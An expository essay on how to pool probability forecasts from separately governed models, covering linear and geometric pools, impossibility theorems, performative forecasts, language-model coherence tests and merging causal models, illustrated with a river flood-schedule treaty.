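Updating the average implicitly changes the weights. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the event is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The first model then implicitly gave the evidence a 32% chance of appearing, and the second gave it 68%. The updated average, 0.80, equals the average of the two updated forecasts with weights of 0.32 and 0.68 instead of one half each. Howard Raiffa proved in 1968 that, in general, each source's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence. Pooling before updating therefore gives the same forecast as pooling after updating only if all sources gave the evidence the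 same probability, if they agree about the event after updating, or if one source has all the weight. Albert Madansky had proved this last result in 1964.

With three or more outcomes, any rule that has unanimity and event-by-event pooling is a linear pool, and the only externally Bayesian linear pools are dictatorships. Dictatorships are therefore the only rules with all three properties.

The geometric pool gives the same forecast whether the models update on shared evidence before pooling or the pooled forecast is updated afterward. Apart from rescaling, updating multiplies each model's probability for an outcome by the same factor L. The pool raises these factors to the powers w₁, …, wₙ and multiplies them together. Since the weights add up to 1, the result is L, the same factor that updating the pooled forecast would apply. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*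 (2026), which attributes the pool to a 1984 paper by Christian Genest, shows that weighted geometric pools are the only pools that satisfy external Bayesianity, unanimity and some technical conditions such as continuity.

The multiplicative pool gives every model a weight of 1, so it counts evidence shared by n models n times, which is why it gives 0.94 in the table. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) confirms that external Bayesianity needs weights that sum to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless credit the multiplicative pool with this property because their definition covers only evidence that rules out some of the listed outcomes. Such evidence multiplies each probability by 0 or 1 before rescaling, and 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Their definition doesn't cover a gauge reading that makes a flood four times likelier.

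The last column of the table describes private evidence. If only the first model receives the reading, the multiplicative pool gives that reading full weight, while the geometric pool gives it half weight.

It is also debatable whether a pool should be externally Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought that a horse called Sugar had probably won yesterday, and Fang thought that she hadn't. A newspaper then reports that she won. It seems reasonable to trust Daniel a little more from now on, and updating the linear pool on the news has this effect, whereas external Bayesianity keeps the weights fixed. For the river, the governments could let weights shift towards whichever model had given the latest readings the highest probability, but each owner would have to report those probabilities. A simpler treaty could keep the linear pool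 with fixed weights and set a cut-off date, so that every forecast takes account of the same public readings.

### Averages preserve sums and break products

Suppose two models each treat X and Y as independent. The first gives both a probability of 0.2, and so gives "X and Y" 0.04. The second gives both 0.8, and so gives "X and Y" 0.64. The average for "X and Y" is 0.34, but the averaged probabilities of X and Y are 0.5 each, which multiply to 0.25. Under the averaged forecast, learning that Y has happened raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.68, although both models treat Y as irrelevant to X.

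With weights w and 1 − w, the gap between the two figures is

w × (1 − w) × (difference between the models on X) × (difference between the models on Y),

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It disappears only if one model has all the weight or the models agree about X or about Y. Robert Laddaga in 1977, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner in 1983, drew attention to this result.

The geometric pool gives 0.25 in this example and keeps X and Y independent. It can lose that independence when the forecasts distinguish finer outcomes. Suppose two models both give each of the four combinations of X and Y a 25% chance. "X and Y" is then split into two versions, to which one model gives 20% and 5% and the other gives 5% and 20%. The geometric pool now gives "X and Y" 21.1%, but independence would require 22.4%, the product of its probabilities for X and Y.

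Researchers disagree about how much this failure matters. Lehrer and Wagner considered it harmless, since nobody has much interest in the accidental links that pooling creates. Elkin and Pettigrew reply with an example in which a bookmaker exploits a couple, Bill and Sue. The two average their probabilities for a coin toss and for rain, and continue to treat the toss and the weather as unrelated. The bookmaker buys four bets from them, one on each combination of coin and weather, each paying $1,000 if it wins. Bill and Sue price two of the bets from the averaged joint probabilities and the other two by multiplying the separate averages. They collect $947.50 for the four bets and must pay out $1,000 whatever happens.

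The loss depends on using both methods. If Bill and Sue priced all four bets from the averaged joint probabilities, they would collect exactly $1,000. The new link between X and Y may also be reasonable. If one model is right and the other is wrong, Y happening is evidence for the model that gave Y a higher probability, and that model also gave X a higher probability. The river commission risks mixing the methods if one office reads a joint probability from the pooled forecast while another multiplies two published probabilities. It could avoid this by publishing the pooled joint probabilities.

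The same arithmetic causes trouble with forecasts of quantities. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who each estimate a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and GDP. All three accept that GDP is the product of the other two figures, and each expert's estimates are consistent with this.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × workers |
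|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

The panel's medians and averages both break the equation. Averages always preserve sums, because the average of several totals is the total of the averages, but they don't preserve products. Geometric means preserve products, so they give a GDP of about 3,004 billion euros by either route, but they would break an equation that made GDP the sum of wages, profits and taxes. The linear and geometric pools differ in a similar way. The linear pool suits the rule that the probabilities of separate outcomes add up, which involves a sum, and the geometric pool suits updating on evidence, which involves a product.

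Dietrich and List prove that the problem is general. They consider any question in which three or more variables constrain one another, and they list six conditions for a rule:

- it accepts any reports that are individually consistent;
- its output is consistent;
- it treats all reporters alike;
- when the group splits between two complete sets of estimates, it favours neither set in advance;
- it settles each variable using only the estimates of that variable;
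- its result doesn't change when one reporter switches to that result.

No rule satisfies all six. Dietrich and List consider the last two the easiest to question, although a rule that breaks either one can let reporters manipulate the outcome. For probabilities, where the constraints are sums, the equal-weight average meets every condition except the last. If half the reporters say 10% and half say 20%, the average is 15%, but it changes if one of them switches to 15%.

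The GDP panel could average productivity and workers and calculate GDP from them, which gives 3,090 billion euros. It could also average GDP and workers and calculate productivity, which gives 100.5 thousand euros instead of 103 thousand. Someone has to decide which variables to average and which to calculate. The panel could instead choose the consistent set of figures that is closest overall to the experts' reports, but then someone has to decide how many euros of error count the same as an error of one worker. The river governments face a similar choice if their models forecast rainfall, reservoir level and flood risk together.

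### Keeping the whole set of forecasts

The impossibility theorems apply to rules that return a single probability for each event. A commission could instead keep several. Elkin and Pettigrew consider two ways to do this. One keeps only the reports, so the flood risk under "adopt" is the set {5%, 10%, 30%}. The other also keeps every weighted average of the reports, which gives the whole range from 5% to 30%.

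| Rule | Unanimity on a single event | Event by event | Externally Bayesian | Preserves independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | yes | no | no |
| Geometric | no | no | yes | no |
| All weighted averages | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The reports themselves | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The set of all weighted averages of the forecasts is externally Bayesian, although an individual average with fixed weights generally isn't. Updating an average on new evidence produces an average of the updated forecasts with different weights, and the set already includes every choice of weights. The set doesn't preserve independence, because an average that mixes several forecasts can make two events dependent even when every forecast treats them as independent. A set containing only the original forecasts is externally Bayesian and also preserves independence.

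Sets also meet a condition, which Elkin and Pettigrew call No Regrets, that no single-number rule can meet. Suppose the commission can buy insurance that pays 100 million euros if the river floods under "adopt". With a pooled forecast of 15%, it would pay up to 15 million, and at that price the upstream government would think it had overpaid by 10 million. With the set, the commission would buy the insurance for at most 5 million and sell it for at least 30 million, and every member would accept those prices.

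Between those prices, the commission would do nothing, even if the downstream government badly wanted cover at 10 million. This is the main drawback of keeping a set. The treaty's test, "adopt unless the pooled flood risk rises by more than two percentage points", also has no single answer, because the risk falls by five points according to the upstream model, falls by two according to the midstream model and rises by fifteen according to the downstream model. The governments would need a further rule, such as comparing the worst cases. That rule would keep the old schedule, whose worst case is 15%, compared with 30% for the new one. The decision would then depend only on the most pessimistic report for each option.

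A set also provides no way to give an extreme report less weight. If one government reported 99%, the range would run from 5% to 99%. Shared evidence doesn't necessarily narrow the range. A soil reading that triples the odds of a flood would widen it from 5–30% to 14–56%. The commission couldn't easily grade its ranges afterwards, because several theorems show that no score for sets of probabilities can guarantee the incentive for honest reporting that the Brier score guarantees for single probabilities.

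Before pooling, a commission can still check whether every report in the set leads to the same decision. If so, the governments don't need to agree on weights. The weights do matter in the river case, because the upstream and midstream figures support adopting the new schedule and the downstream figures don't.

### Whether language models supply coherent forecasts

Most of these theorems assume that each model's own probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Someone who bets on probabilities that break those laws can lose money whatever happens. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning would pay up to 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, spending $1.20 on two bets that together return at most $1.

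A commission could repair incoherent reports before or after pooling, and the order can matter. Suppose one model gives 50%, 40% and 30% to three exclusive outcomes, and another gives 20%, 20% and 60%. If the commission rescales the first report to sum to 100% and then averages, the third outcome gets 42.5%. If it averages and then rescales, the third outcome gets 40.9%. The geometric pool gives 41.5% in either order, because the rescaling factor cancels out. Elkin and Pettigrew present this agreement as an argument for the geometric pool.

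When a model omits a probability that can be calculated from its others, Pettigrew fills it in before averaging, instead of rescaling the averages afterwards. When it can't be calculated, one proposal, described by Elkin and Pettigrew, is to spread the remaining probability as evenly as possible over the missing outcomes. If a model gives only 80% for the first of three outcomes, its forecast would then be treated as 80%, 10% and 10%.

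Early tests found that language models' forecasts were often incoherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) asked models sets of logically related forecasting questions, such as whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't. It measured each inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers. A model failed a check if its violation was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check comparing an event with its opposite 58% of the time, and gave clearly different answers to two wordings of the same question 56% of the time.

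Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent conditional probabilities also had better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles, partly because stronger models do better on both measures. Using the trader's corrections to repair one kind of inconsistency improved the model on that check, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always forecast 50% would pass several of the checks.

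Those models are now old, and some of the simplest errors have become rare. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to 1. It also cites evidence that methods for improving calibration can leave violations of the probability laws unchanged, so an owner that has calibrated its model hasn't necessarily made it coherent.

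*OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models in English on the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. Three never broke it, and the other two broke it in 5% and 10% of cases. The models did much worse on a dose-response test, in which the probability of an effect should consistently rise or consistently fall as its cause gets stronger. They reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of cases. This requirement comes more from how the world works than from the laws of probability, but a flood model that gave a lower risk for 80 millimetres of rain than for 60 would be just as much of a problem for the commission. Gemini Flash 3 reversed the order in 33% of cases in English and 47% in Japanese, which suggests that governments should settle the language of the questions as well as their wording.

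The most detailed recent test is of the law of total probability. In the river example, this law requires the probability of a flood to equal the probability of a wet spring times the probability of a flood given a wet spring, plus the same product for a dry spring. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records and asked for each probability in the law in a separate conversation. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%, and the correct probability of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it isn't. These combine to 30.7%, which should match the model's answer when asked directly for the probability of closure.

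Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined one in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate persistent inconsistency from noise that changes with the wording.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
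| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part is an average that gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. The estimates are rough because they rest on 57 items. For Opus, Grok and GLM, the data are compatible with zero persistent inconsistency.

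For the two most coherent models, the average gap is under two percentage points. A gap of 0.26 would raise a flood risk of 10% to 12.6%, enough to cross the treaty's two-point threshold. An owner could then change the vote by choosing whether to ask its model directly or build the answer from parts.

Owners can reduce rewording noise by asking many times and averaging, but this doesn't remove the persistent part. Potash found that it varied from item to item and had little common direction, so a fixed correction wouldn't work either. Longer reasoning didn't help. The gaps were close to zero on simple calculations where the records stated every number. For five of the seven models, they were clearly larger when a claim combined several linked sub-claims, even with every number stated. They were largest when the records for such claims also used words such as "usually" in place of numbers.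 Verbal descriptions caused less trouble when the records described a machine that had one of three possible faults, where six of the seven models had average gaps of 0.11 or less. Real forecasts about rivers and treaties presumably resemble the linked claims more than the simple calculations.

The gap is a useful warning sign because calculating it doesn't require knowing the true answer. Within every model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with gaps of 0.1 or less. Part of this difference is automatic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two disagreed, Gemini's combined answers tended to be better than its direct ones, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's tended to be worse.

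Separately governed models could take such a test without anyone inspecting their weights or private data. But Potash had direct access to all seven models, while a government would see only the answers that other owners chose to send. An owner could make false forecasts consistent before sending them. The test also included a few questions about what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, rather than just observed who had received it. On one of these, DeepSeek and GLM gave the observed rate, although each had correctly answered every part of the calculation that leads to the right answer.

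## Pooling forecasts that depend on the action taken

Each model gives the river commission two probabilities of a serious flood in the next five years, one for each schedule. A single probability would depend on a guess about which schedule the governments were going to choose, and they might choose the other one after reading the forecasts. Even with two probabilities, "the flood risk if we adopt" a schedule can mean more than one thing, and some ways of pooling the forecasts rank the schedules wrongly.

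### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified epidemic example to show that a single forecast can be impossible to get right. Policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always happen. A forecast above 50%, such as 80%, leads to distancing and makes the true probability 0%, while a forecast of 50% or lower, such as 30%, leads to no distancing and makes it 100%. No forecast can therefore be correct, even if the forecaster understands the disease perfectly.

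Two numbers solve the problem: 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policymakers compare them, order distancing and see few infections, as forecast.

Boeken and colleagues also prove when this works in general. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences. The diagram guarantees that a correct set of forecasts exists, one for each action, if and only if it leaves no link between the forecast and the outcome once we know the action. In that case,

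P(outcome | action, published forecast) = P(outcome | action),

and there is exactly one correct forecast. If a link remains, some causal mechanisms that fit the diagram have no correct forecast, although others may.

The condition holds, for example, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Either requirement could fail in the river example. Suppose the downstream capital reads the 30% forecast and dredges its channel, which lowers the river at the gauge. The forecast has then changed the flood risk without changing the schedule. Or suppose the governments see a confidential snow survey that the models lack. If they keep the old schedule although the forecasts favour the new one, the survey was probably alarming, so the forecast and the decision together give more information about floods than the decision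 alone.

The commission can deal with the dredging by adding it to the conditions and asking for the risk under "adopt and dredge", "adopt and don't dredge", and so on. The theorem allows this, but each extra yes/no condition doubles the number of forecasts. Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid forecasters instead forecast only a short time ahead, before policy changes could have much effect, but that wouldn't help with a five-year flood risk.

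Nobody can check the whole set of forecasts afterwards, because the river runs under only one schedule. Boeken and colleagues call a set observationally correct if it is right for the actions that could follow its publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the others. A model could be badly wrong about the rejected schedule without anyone finding out, which also makes it hard to reward honest forecasts.

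When the forecast still affects the outcome, there may be several correct answers instead of none. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI predictor how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the predictor announces 10%, her chance of success becomes 10%, and the same is true of 80% and 90%. Her question gives the predictor no basis for choosing among the three, yet its choice determines her chance of success. Heitzig objects to predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast, because that prediction describes the wrong world as soon as somebody reads it.

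In Heitzig's solution, the predictor reports a set of probabilities. It chooses the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all or part of that set. To find this set, the predictor starts with the probability that would hold if it declined to answer. It then adds the probability that would result from publishing that number, and continues until no new probabilities appear.

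Suppose that downstream farmers neglect their drainage ditches when a flood forecast looks bad. With no forecast the risk is 20%, and with one it is 15% plus half of the highest figure published. Publishing 20% would raise the risk to 25%, publishing 25% would raise it to 27.5%, and repeating this step brings the risk toward 30%. If the answer has to be an interval, the rule gives 20% to 30%. Only 30% would come true if published alone, but the interval always includes the no-forecast figure. The rule therefore removes the predictor's discretion but makes the forecast less precise. It can also miss self-fulfilling values far from the starting point, and Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all.

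### Observed actions and imposed actions

"The flood risk if we adopt" could mean the risk in cases where we observe that somebody has adopted the schedule, or the risk if somebody imposes it. Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

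A flood model that learned from historical records could make the same mistake. Suppose that dam operators on similar rivers usually held back meltwater when there was little snow and released it when there was a lot:

| Spring | Share of years | How often operators held water back | Flood if held back | Flood if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 50% | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| Heavy snow | 50% | 10% | 20% | 16% |

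Holding water back is riskier than releasing it in both light-snow and heavy-snow years. But nine in ten of the years when operators held it back were light-snow years, so floods followed in 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6% of them. Only one in ten of the years when operators released it were light-snow years, so floods followed in 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 16% = 14.6% of those. A model that outputs these frequencies makes holding back look much safer. Light-snow and heavy-snow years are equally common, so if a treaty imposes one policy every year, the flood risk is 12% for holding back and 9% for releasing.

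Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) attributes it to averaging the two options with different weights. Here light-snow years get a weight of 0.9 in one average and 0.1 in the other. The imposed risk uses the same weights, one half each, for both options.

The same difference can arise when decision-makers know something that the forecasters don't. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, a blog post about betting markets that advise on decisions, gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. If the board knows the true effect of dismissal and outsiders don't, the outsiders' forecast of the share price after a dismissal covers only the cases where the board had good reason to dismiss. The post argues that serious distortions are rare, and suggests telling the forecasters what the decision-makers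 know or basing the decision directly on the forecasts. It also proposes rejecting about 5% of approved changes at random, to show what happens when a change is refused for no reason.

Choosing the action by the pooled forecast doesn't remove the problem for separately governed models, because the pooled forecast uses information that each model lacks. In an example from Dynomight's essay, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A group will flip whichever coin its members collectively rate higher. Coin B has a 59% chance of landing heads if somebody simply flips it. But if the group chooses coin B, some members have probably found out that it always lands heads, so the chance of heads given that choice is higher and may be above 60%.

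In the same way, a model asked about floods "if the governments adopt the new schedule" could lower its risk estimate because the governments would adopt the schedule only if the other models had favourable evidence. The pooled forecast would then count that evidence twice, once in the other models' reports and once in this model's. The commission could avoid this by asking for the risk "if the commission imposes the new schedule on 1 April, for whatever reason".

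### How averaging can reverse a unanimous ranking

Even if every model answers the right question, the commission can still go wrong by pooling too much at once. Suppose that two models forecast both the governments' decision and the harm that follows:

| | Chance of "adopt" | Harm if "adopt" | Harm if "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Model A is much more pessimistic than model B, but both rank "adopt" as safer. Multiplying the chance of each decision by the chance of harm after it gives each model's full distribution over the four possible results, which the commission can average:

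| Result | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, harm | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.1825 |
| Adopt, no harm | 0.54 | 0.095 | 0.3175 |
| Keep, harm | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Keep, no harm | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

In the average, the chance of "adopt" is 0.1825 + 0.3175 = 0.5, so the chance of harm if the governments adopt is 0.1825 ÷ 0.5 = 0.365. The chance of harm if they keep the old schedule is 0.07 ÷ 0.5 = 0.14. The pooled forecast makes "adopt" look more than twice as dangerous as keeping the old schedule, although both models give "adopt" a lower chance of harm.

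When an average of several models' forecasts is updated on an action, the models that expected that action gain weight. Suppose model A expected "adopt" and model B didn't, so that model A gets a weight of 0.9 under "adopt" and 0.1 under "keep", with the rest going to model B. The pooled probability of the outcome is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365 under "adopt" and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14 under "keep". Each model considers the outcome less likely under "adopt", but the pooled forecast makes it more likely, only because the models disagreed about which action would be taken.

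The fix is to pool action by action and ignore the models' forecasts of the decision. With equal weights, the pooled harm is (0.4 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.225 under "adopt" and (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.30 under "keep". As long as each model's weight is the same for both options, a linear pool can't reverse a ranking that all the models share.

The geometric pool is externally Bayesian, so it treats the decision like any other shared evidence and gives 0.158 and 0.25 whether the commission pools the full distributions or pools action by action. But a commission could average the full distributions without realising it. Suppose each model simulated 1,000 possible futures, including the negotiations, and an analyst put all 2,000 in one file and counted the harms. The file would contain 1,000 futures with the new schedule, 365 of them harmful, and 1,000 with the old one, 140 of them harmful.

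### Merging causal models

Pooling two numbers per model leaves out the reasoning behind them. If the upstream model is better on snowmelt and the downstream model is better on the river channel, the governments may want to combine those parts of the models. To do that, they need to agree on what causes what.

*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of an aid agency that asks three experts about rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. One expert thinks conflict causes famine directly, another thinks it does so only by reducing crop yields, and the third thinks it does both. Averages don't preserve independence, so pooling the experts' probabilities can lose even the causal claims they all accept. The paper therefore proposes settling the causal diagram before the probabilities.

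An obvious way to settle the diagram is a majority vote on each arrow, but the result may contain a loop. Suppose the three experts have these views:

- yields affect famine, which affects conflict;
- famine affects conflict, which affects yields;
- conflict affects yields, which affect famine.

Each arrow has two votes out of three, so the majority's diagram runs from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more factors, no rule for merging diagrams meets all of these conditions:

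- it accepts any combination of loop-free diagrams;
- it never produces a loop;
- it decides each arrow using only the opinions about that arrow, and doesn't favour including or excluding it;
- it doesn't simply copy one fixed expert every time.

If the river governments can date every factor, such as snowpack in March, the schedule in April, the reservoir level in June and a storm in July, voting cannot produce a loop under any majority rule, because causes come before effects. Without an agreed order in time, each arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the voters to rule out loops, where m is the number of factors. For four factors and three governments, that means more than 2.25 votes, so every arrow would need unanimous support.

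The governments could also vote on the arrows one at a time and skip any that would complete a loop. The result then depends on the order of voting, which whoever sets the order can exploit. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) derives the order from the diagrams themselves, ranking arrows by their distance from the quantity to be predicted, which leaves that person fewer choices.

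Voting on arrows can also remove an effect that everyone believes in. Suppose all three governments think the new schedule affects floods, but one thinks it works through a fuller reservoir, another through wetter soil and the third through silt in the channel. Each route gets one vote out of three, so a majority vote removes them all, and the merged diagram shows the schedule having no effect on floods.

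Once the diagram is settled, Bradley and colleagues pool one conditional probability at a time. If rainfall affects yields, yields affect conflict, and both yields and conflict affect famine, then

P(all four) = P(rainfall) × P(yields | rainfall) × P(conflict | yields) × P(famine | yields, conflict).

With two levels for each factor, every expert supplies nine numbers instead of the 15 that a full distribution needs. Unlike in a single linear pool, the weights can also differ from one factor to the next, so the climatologist can get the most weight on rainfall and the political scientist the most on conflict. The river governments could similarly give the upstream model more weight on snowmelt and the downstream model more weight on the channel.

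However, pooling part by part can overturn a unanimous ranking too. In the following invented case, both models put the flood risk at 15% under "adopt" and 20% under "keep":

| | Chance of a wet spring | "Adopt", wet | "Adopt", dry | "Keep", wet or dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Pooled | 50% | 35% | 35% | 20% |

The pooled risk under "adopt" is 35% because each model forecasts the kind of spring that the other rates as dangerous. That figure makes sense if a model could be right about the weather but wrong about the dam, or the reverse. If one of the models is right about both, the risk is 15%. The commission could calculate the risk under both assumptions and, if the gap is large, examine the disagreement about springs before voting.

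It is also unclear what an expert who rejects the agreed diagram should report. For example, someone who thinks famine causes conflict may have to give the probability of conflict given poor crop yields. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three possible answers: the probability after observing poor yields, the probability if something outside the system forced yields down, and the probability supposing the group's diagram were true. They leave open how to work out the third from the expert's own beliefs.

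Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, instead merge only compatible models. Their experts supply equations as well as arrows. Two models are compatible if, for every factor they share, they agree on how it responds to the other shared factors and one model describes its causes in at least as much detail as the other does. The merged model takes each factor's equation from the more detailed model.

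One of their examples concerns domestic violence. In one expert's model, arrest policy affects violence, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and the call affects whether the police make an arrest. In the other expert's model, violence affects arrests, and arrests affect repeat violence through legal and social sanctions. Under some assumptions about background factors, the two models can be joined into a single chain and used to work out how a change in arrest policy affects repeat violence, which neither model is enough to do alone.

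Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a loop and preserves each model's conclusions. They reject the 2014 requirement that a rule should not favour including or excluding an arrow, since their method includes an arrow between shared factors only if both models have it. They consider the other conditions met, including the requirement that a rule accept any combination of diagrams. But their merge is undefined for incompatible models, so in practice they avoid the impossibility result partly by excluding some combinations. For example, two of the famine experts have incompatible models because one thinks that conflict acts only through crop yields and the other thinks that it acts directly. In such cases, they propose that the decision-maker give each possible merged model a probability based on the experts' reliability, and use these probabilities to calculate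 the chance that an intervention works.

Some apparent conflicts arise only because an expert never looked at a factor. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, ask each expert to list the factors they considered and the ones they found to matter. In their example, one chemist knows how temperature affects a reaction, and the other knows how temperature affects the supply of an ingredient. Alrajeh and colleagues would treat this as a disagreement because the second chemist's model has no arrow from temperature to the reaction. If the second chemist never considered that arrow, Friedenberg and Halpern use the first chemist's equation for the reaction, provided it can reproduce the second chemist's observations. They take the equation for the ingredient from the second chemist.

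This method can still create loops. It can also reconcile models too easily, by assuming a different hidden condition for each observation that doesn't fit. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest counting the hidden conditions needed and refusing to merge when there are too many.

Both methods suit the river example in principle. The upstream model could supply the equation for water released from the dam, and the downstream model the equation for the gauge at the capital. But the owners would have to disclose their models' causal assumptions, which reveal much more than a forecast does. A language model also has no written set of equations. Its owner can ask it for some, but its forecasts may not follow from them, since Potash found that language models' direct answers to a question often differ from the answers calculated from their responses to its parts.

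### When the models list different outcomes

All of these methods assume that the models' terms refer to the same things. Alrajeh and colleagues state explicitly that if two experts use the same name for a factor, they must mean the same phenomenon. If one model counts only floods that reach houses and another counts any flood above the gauge mark, the commission needs to convert the reports to a common definition before pooling them.

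The simplest case is when one model's list of outcomes is more detailed than another's. If the upstream model gives 5% for "flood", and the midstream model gives 2% for "severe flood" and 8% for "minor flood", the commission can add the midstream figures and pool the 10% total with the upstream 5%. With a geometric pool, the governments would have to agree on the list before pooling, for the reason given in the example of the spring and summer floods.

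If the decision depends on severe floods, the commission has to split the upstream model's 5% into severe and minor floods. It could use the midstream model's ratio of one severe flood to four minor ones, which gives 1% and 4%. The pooled risk of a severe flood is then 1.5%, but the ratio comes from only one model, and the commission should say so when it publishes the figure.

When models forecast overlapping categories and the probability of one category doesn't determine the probability of the other, their reports may support only a range for the pooled forecast. For example, one model might give a 10% chance that the river rises above six metres, and another a 4% chance that it rises above eight. The first model's probability for eight metres could be anything from 0% to 10%, so the average of the two lies between 2% and 7%. It would be better to ask the first model for its eight-metre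 probability than to pick a number in that range.

A harm missing from some reports is harder to handle, because a blank can mean several things. Suppose the downstream model gives a 12% chance that warm, still water in the fuller reservoir causes a toxic algae bloom in the capital's drinking water, and the other models' reports don't mention algae. Those models may have assessed the risk and found it negligible, or never assessed it, or their owners may have left it out. If the commission treats the blanks as zeros, the linear pool gives 4% and the geometric pool gives exactly 0%, because a single zero makes the geometric pool zero whatever the other reports contain. If it pools only the reports it has, the result is 12%, as though the other models would also have given 12%.

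The governments could avoid most of this by collecting the harms in two rounds. In the first, each model lists every harm it can identify, and the commission combines the lists. In the second, every model forecasts every harm on the combined list and may answer "not considered", which is recorded separately from 0%. Friedenberg and Halpern's list of factors considered would serve the same purpose for causes.

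For models that still have nothing to contribute, *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) shows how to combine reports from people who don't share the same concepts. One juror may notice a suspicious smile that the others wouldn't have recognised as suspicious. The group can use that evidence without understanding it if it knows how far the evidence moved the juror's opinion, so each member reports two probabilities, one from before seeing their private evidence and one from after. If the members' evidence is independent, the group multiplies its own prior odds by the factor by which each member's odds changed. This extends the correction for a shared prior to members who started from different priors.

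If the governments agree on a base rate of 3% for algae blooms and the downstream model forecasts 12%, its evidence multiplied the odds by about 4.4. Models with no evidence about algae multiply the odds by 1, so the pooled forecast is 12%. Averaging 12% with two reports of 3% would give 6%, diluting the only relevant evidence. The members can keep their evidence private but must still share a list of hypotheses, so a model that has no concept of an algae bloom would need the base rate from the commission. The method also gives full weight to the downstream government's report, which is risky when that government has a stake in the decision.

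The governments need a forecast of every harm on their list under every option. People tend to ask about the dangers of a new schedule and can easily leave out the familiar dangers of the old one. If the commission asked about algae blooms only under "adopt", the old schedule would look safer because nobody had asked how often blooms already happen.

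## From a pooled forecast to a joint decision

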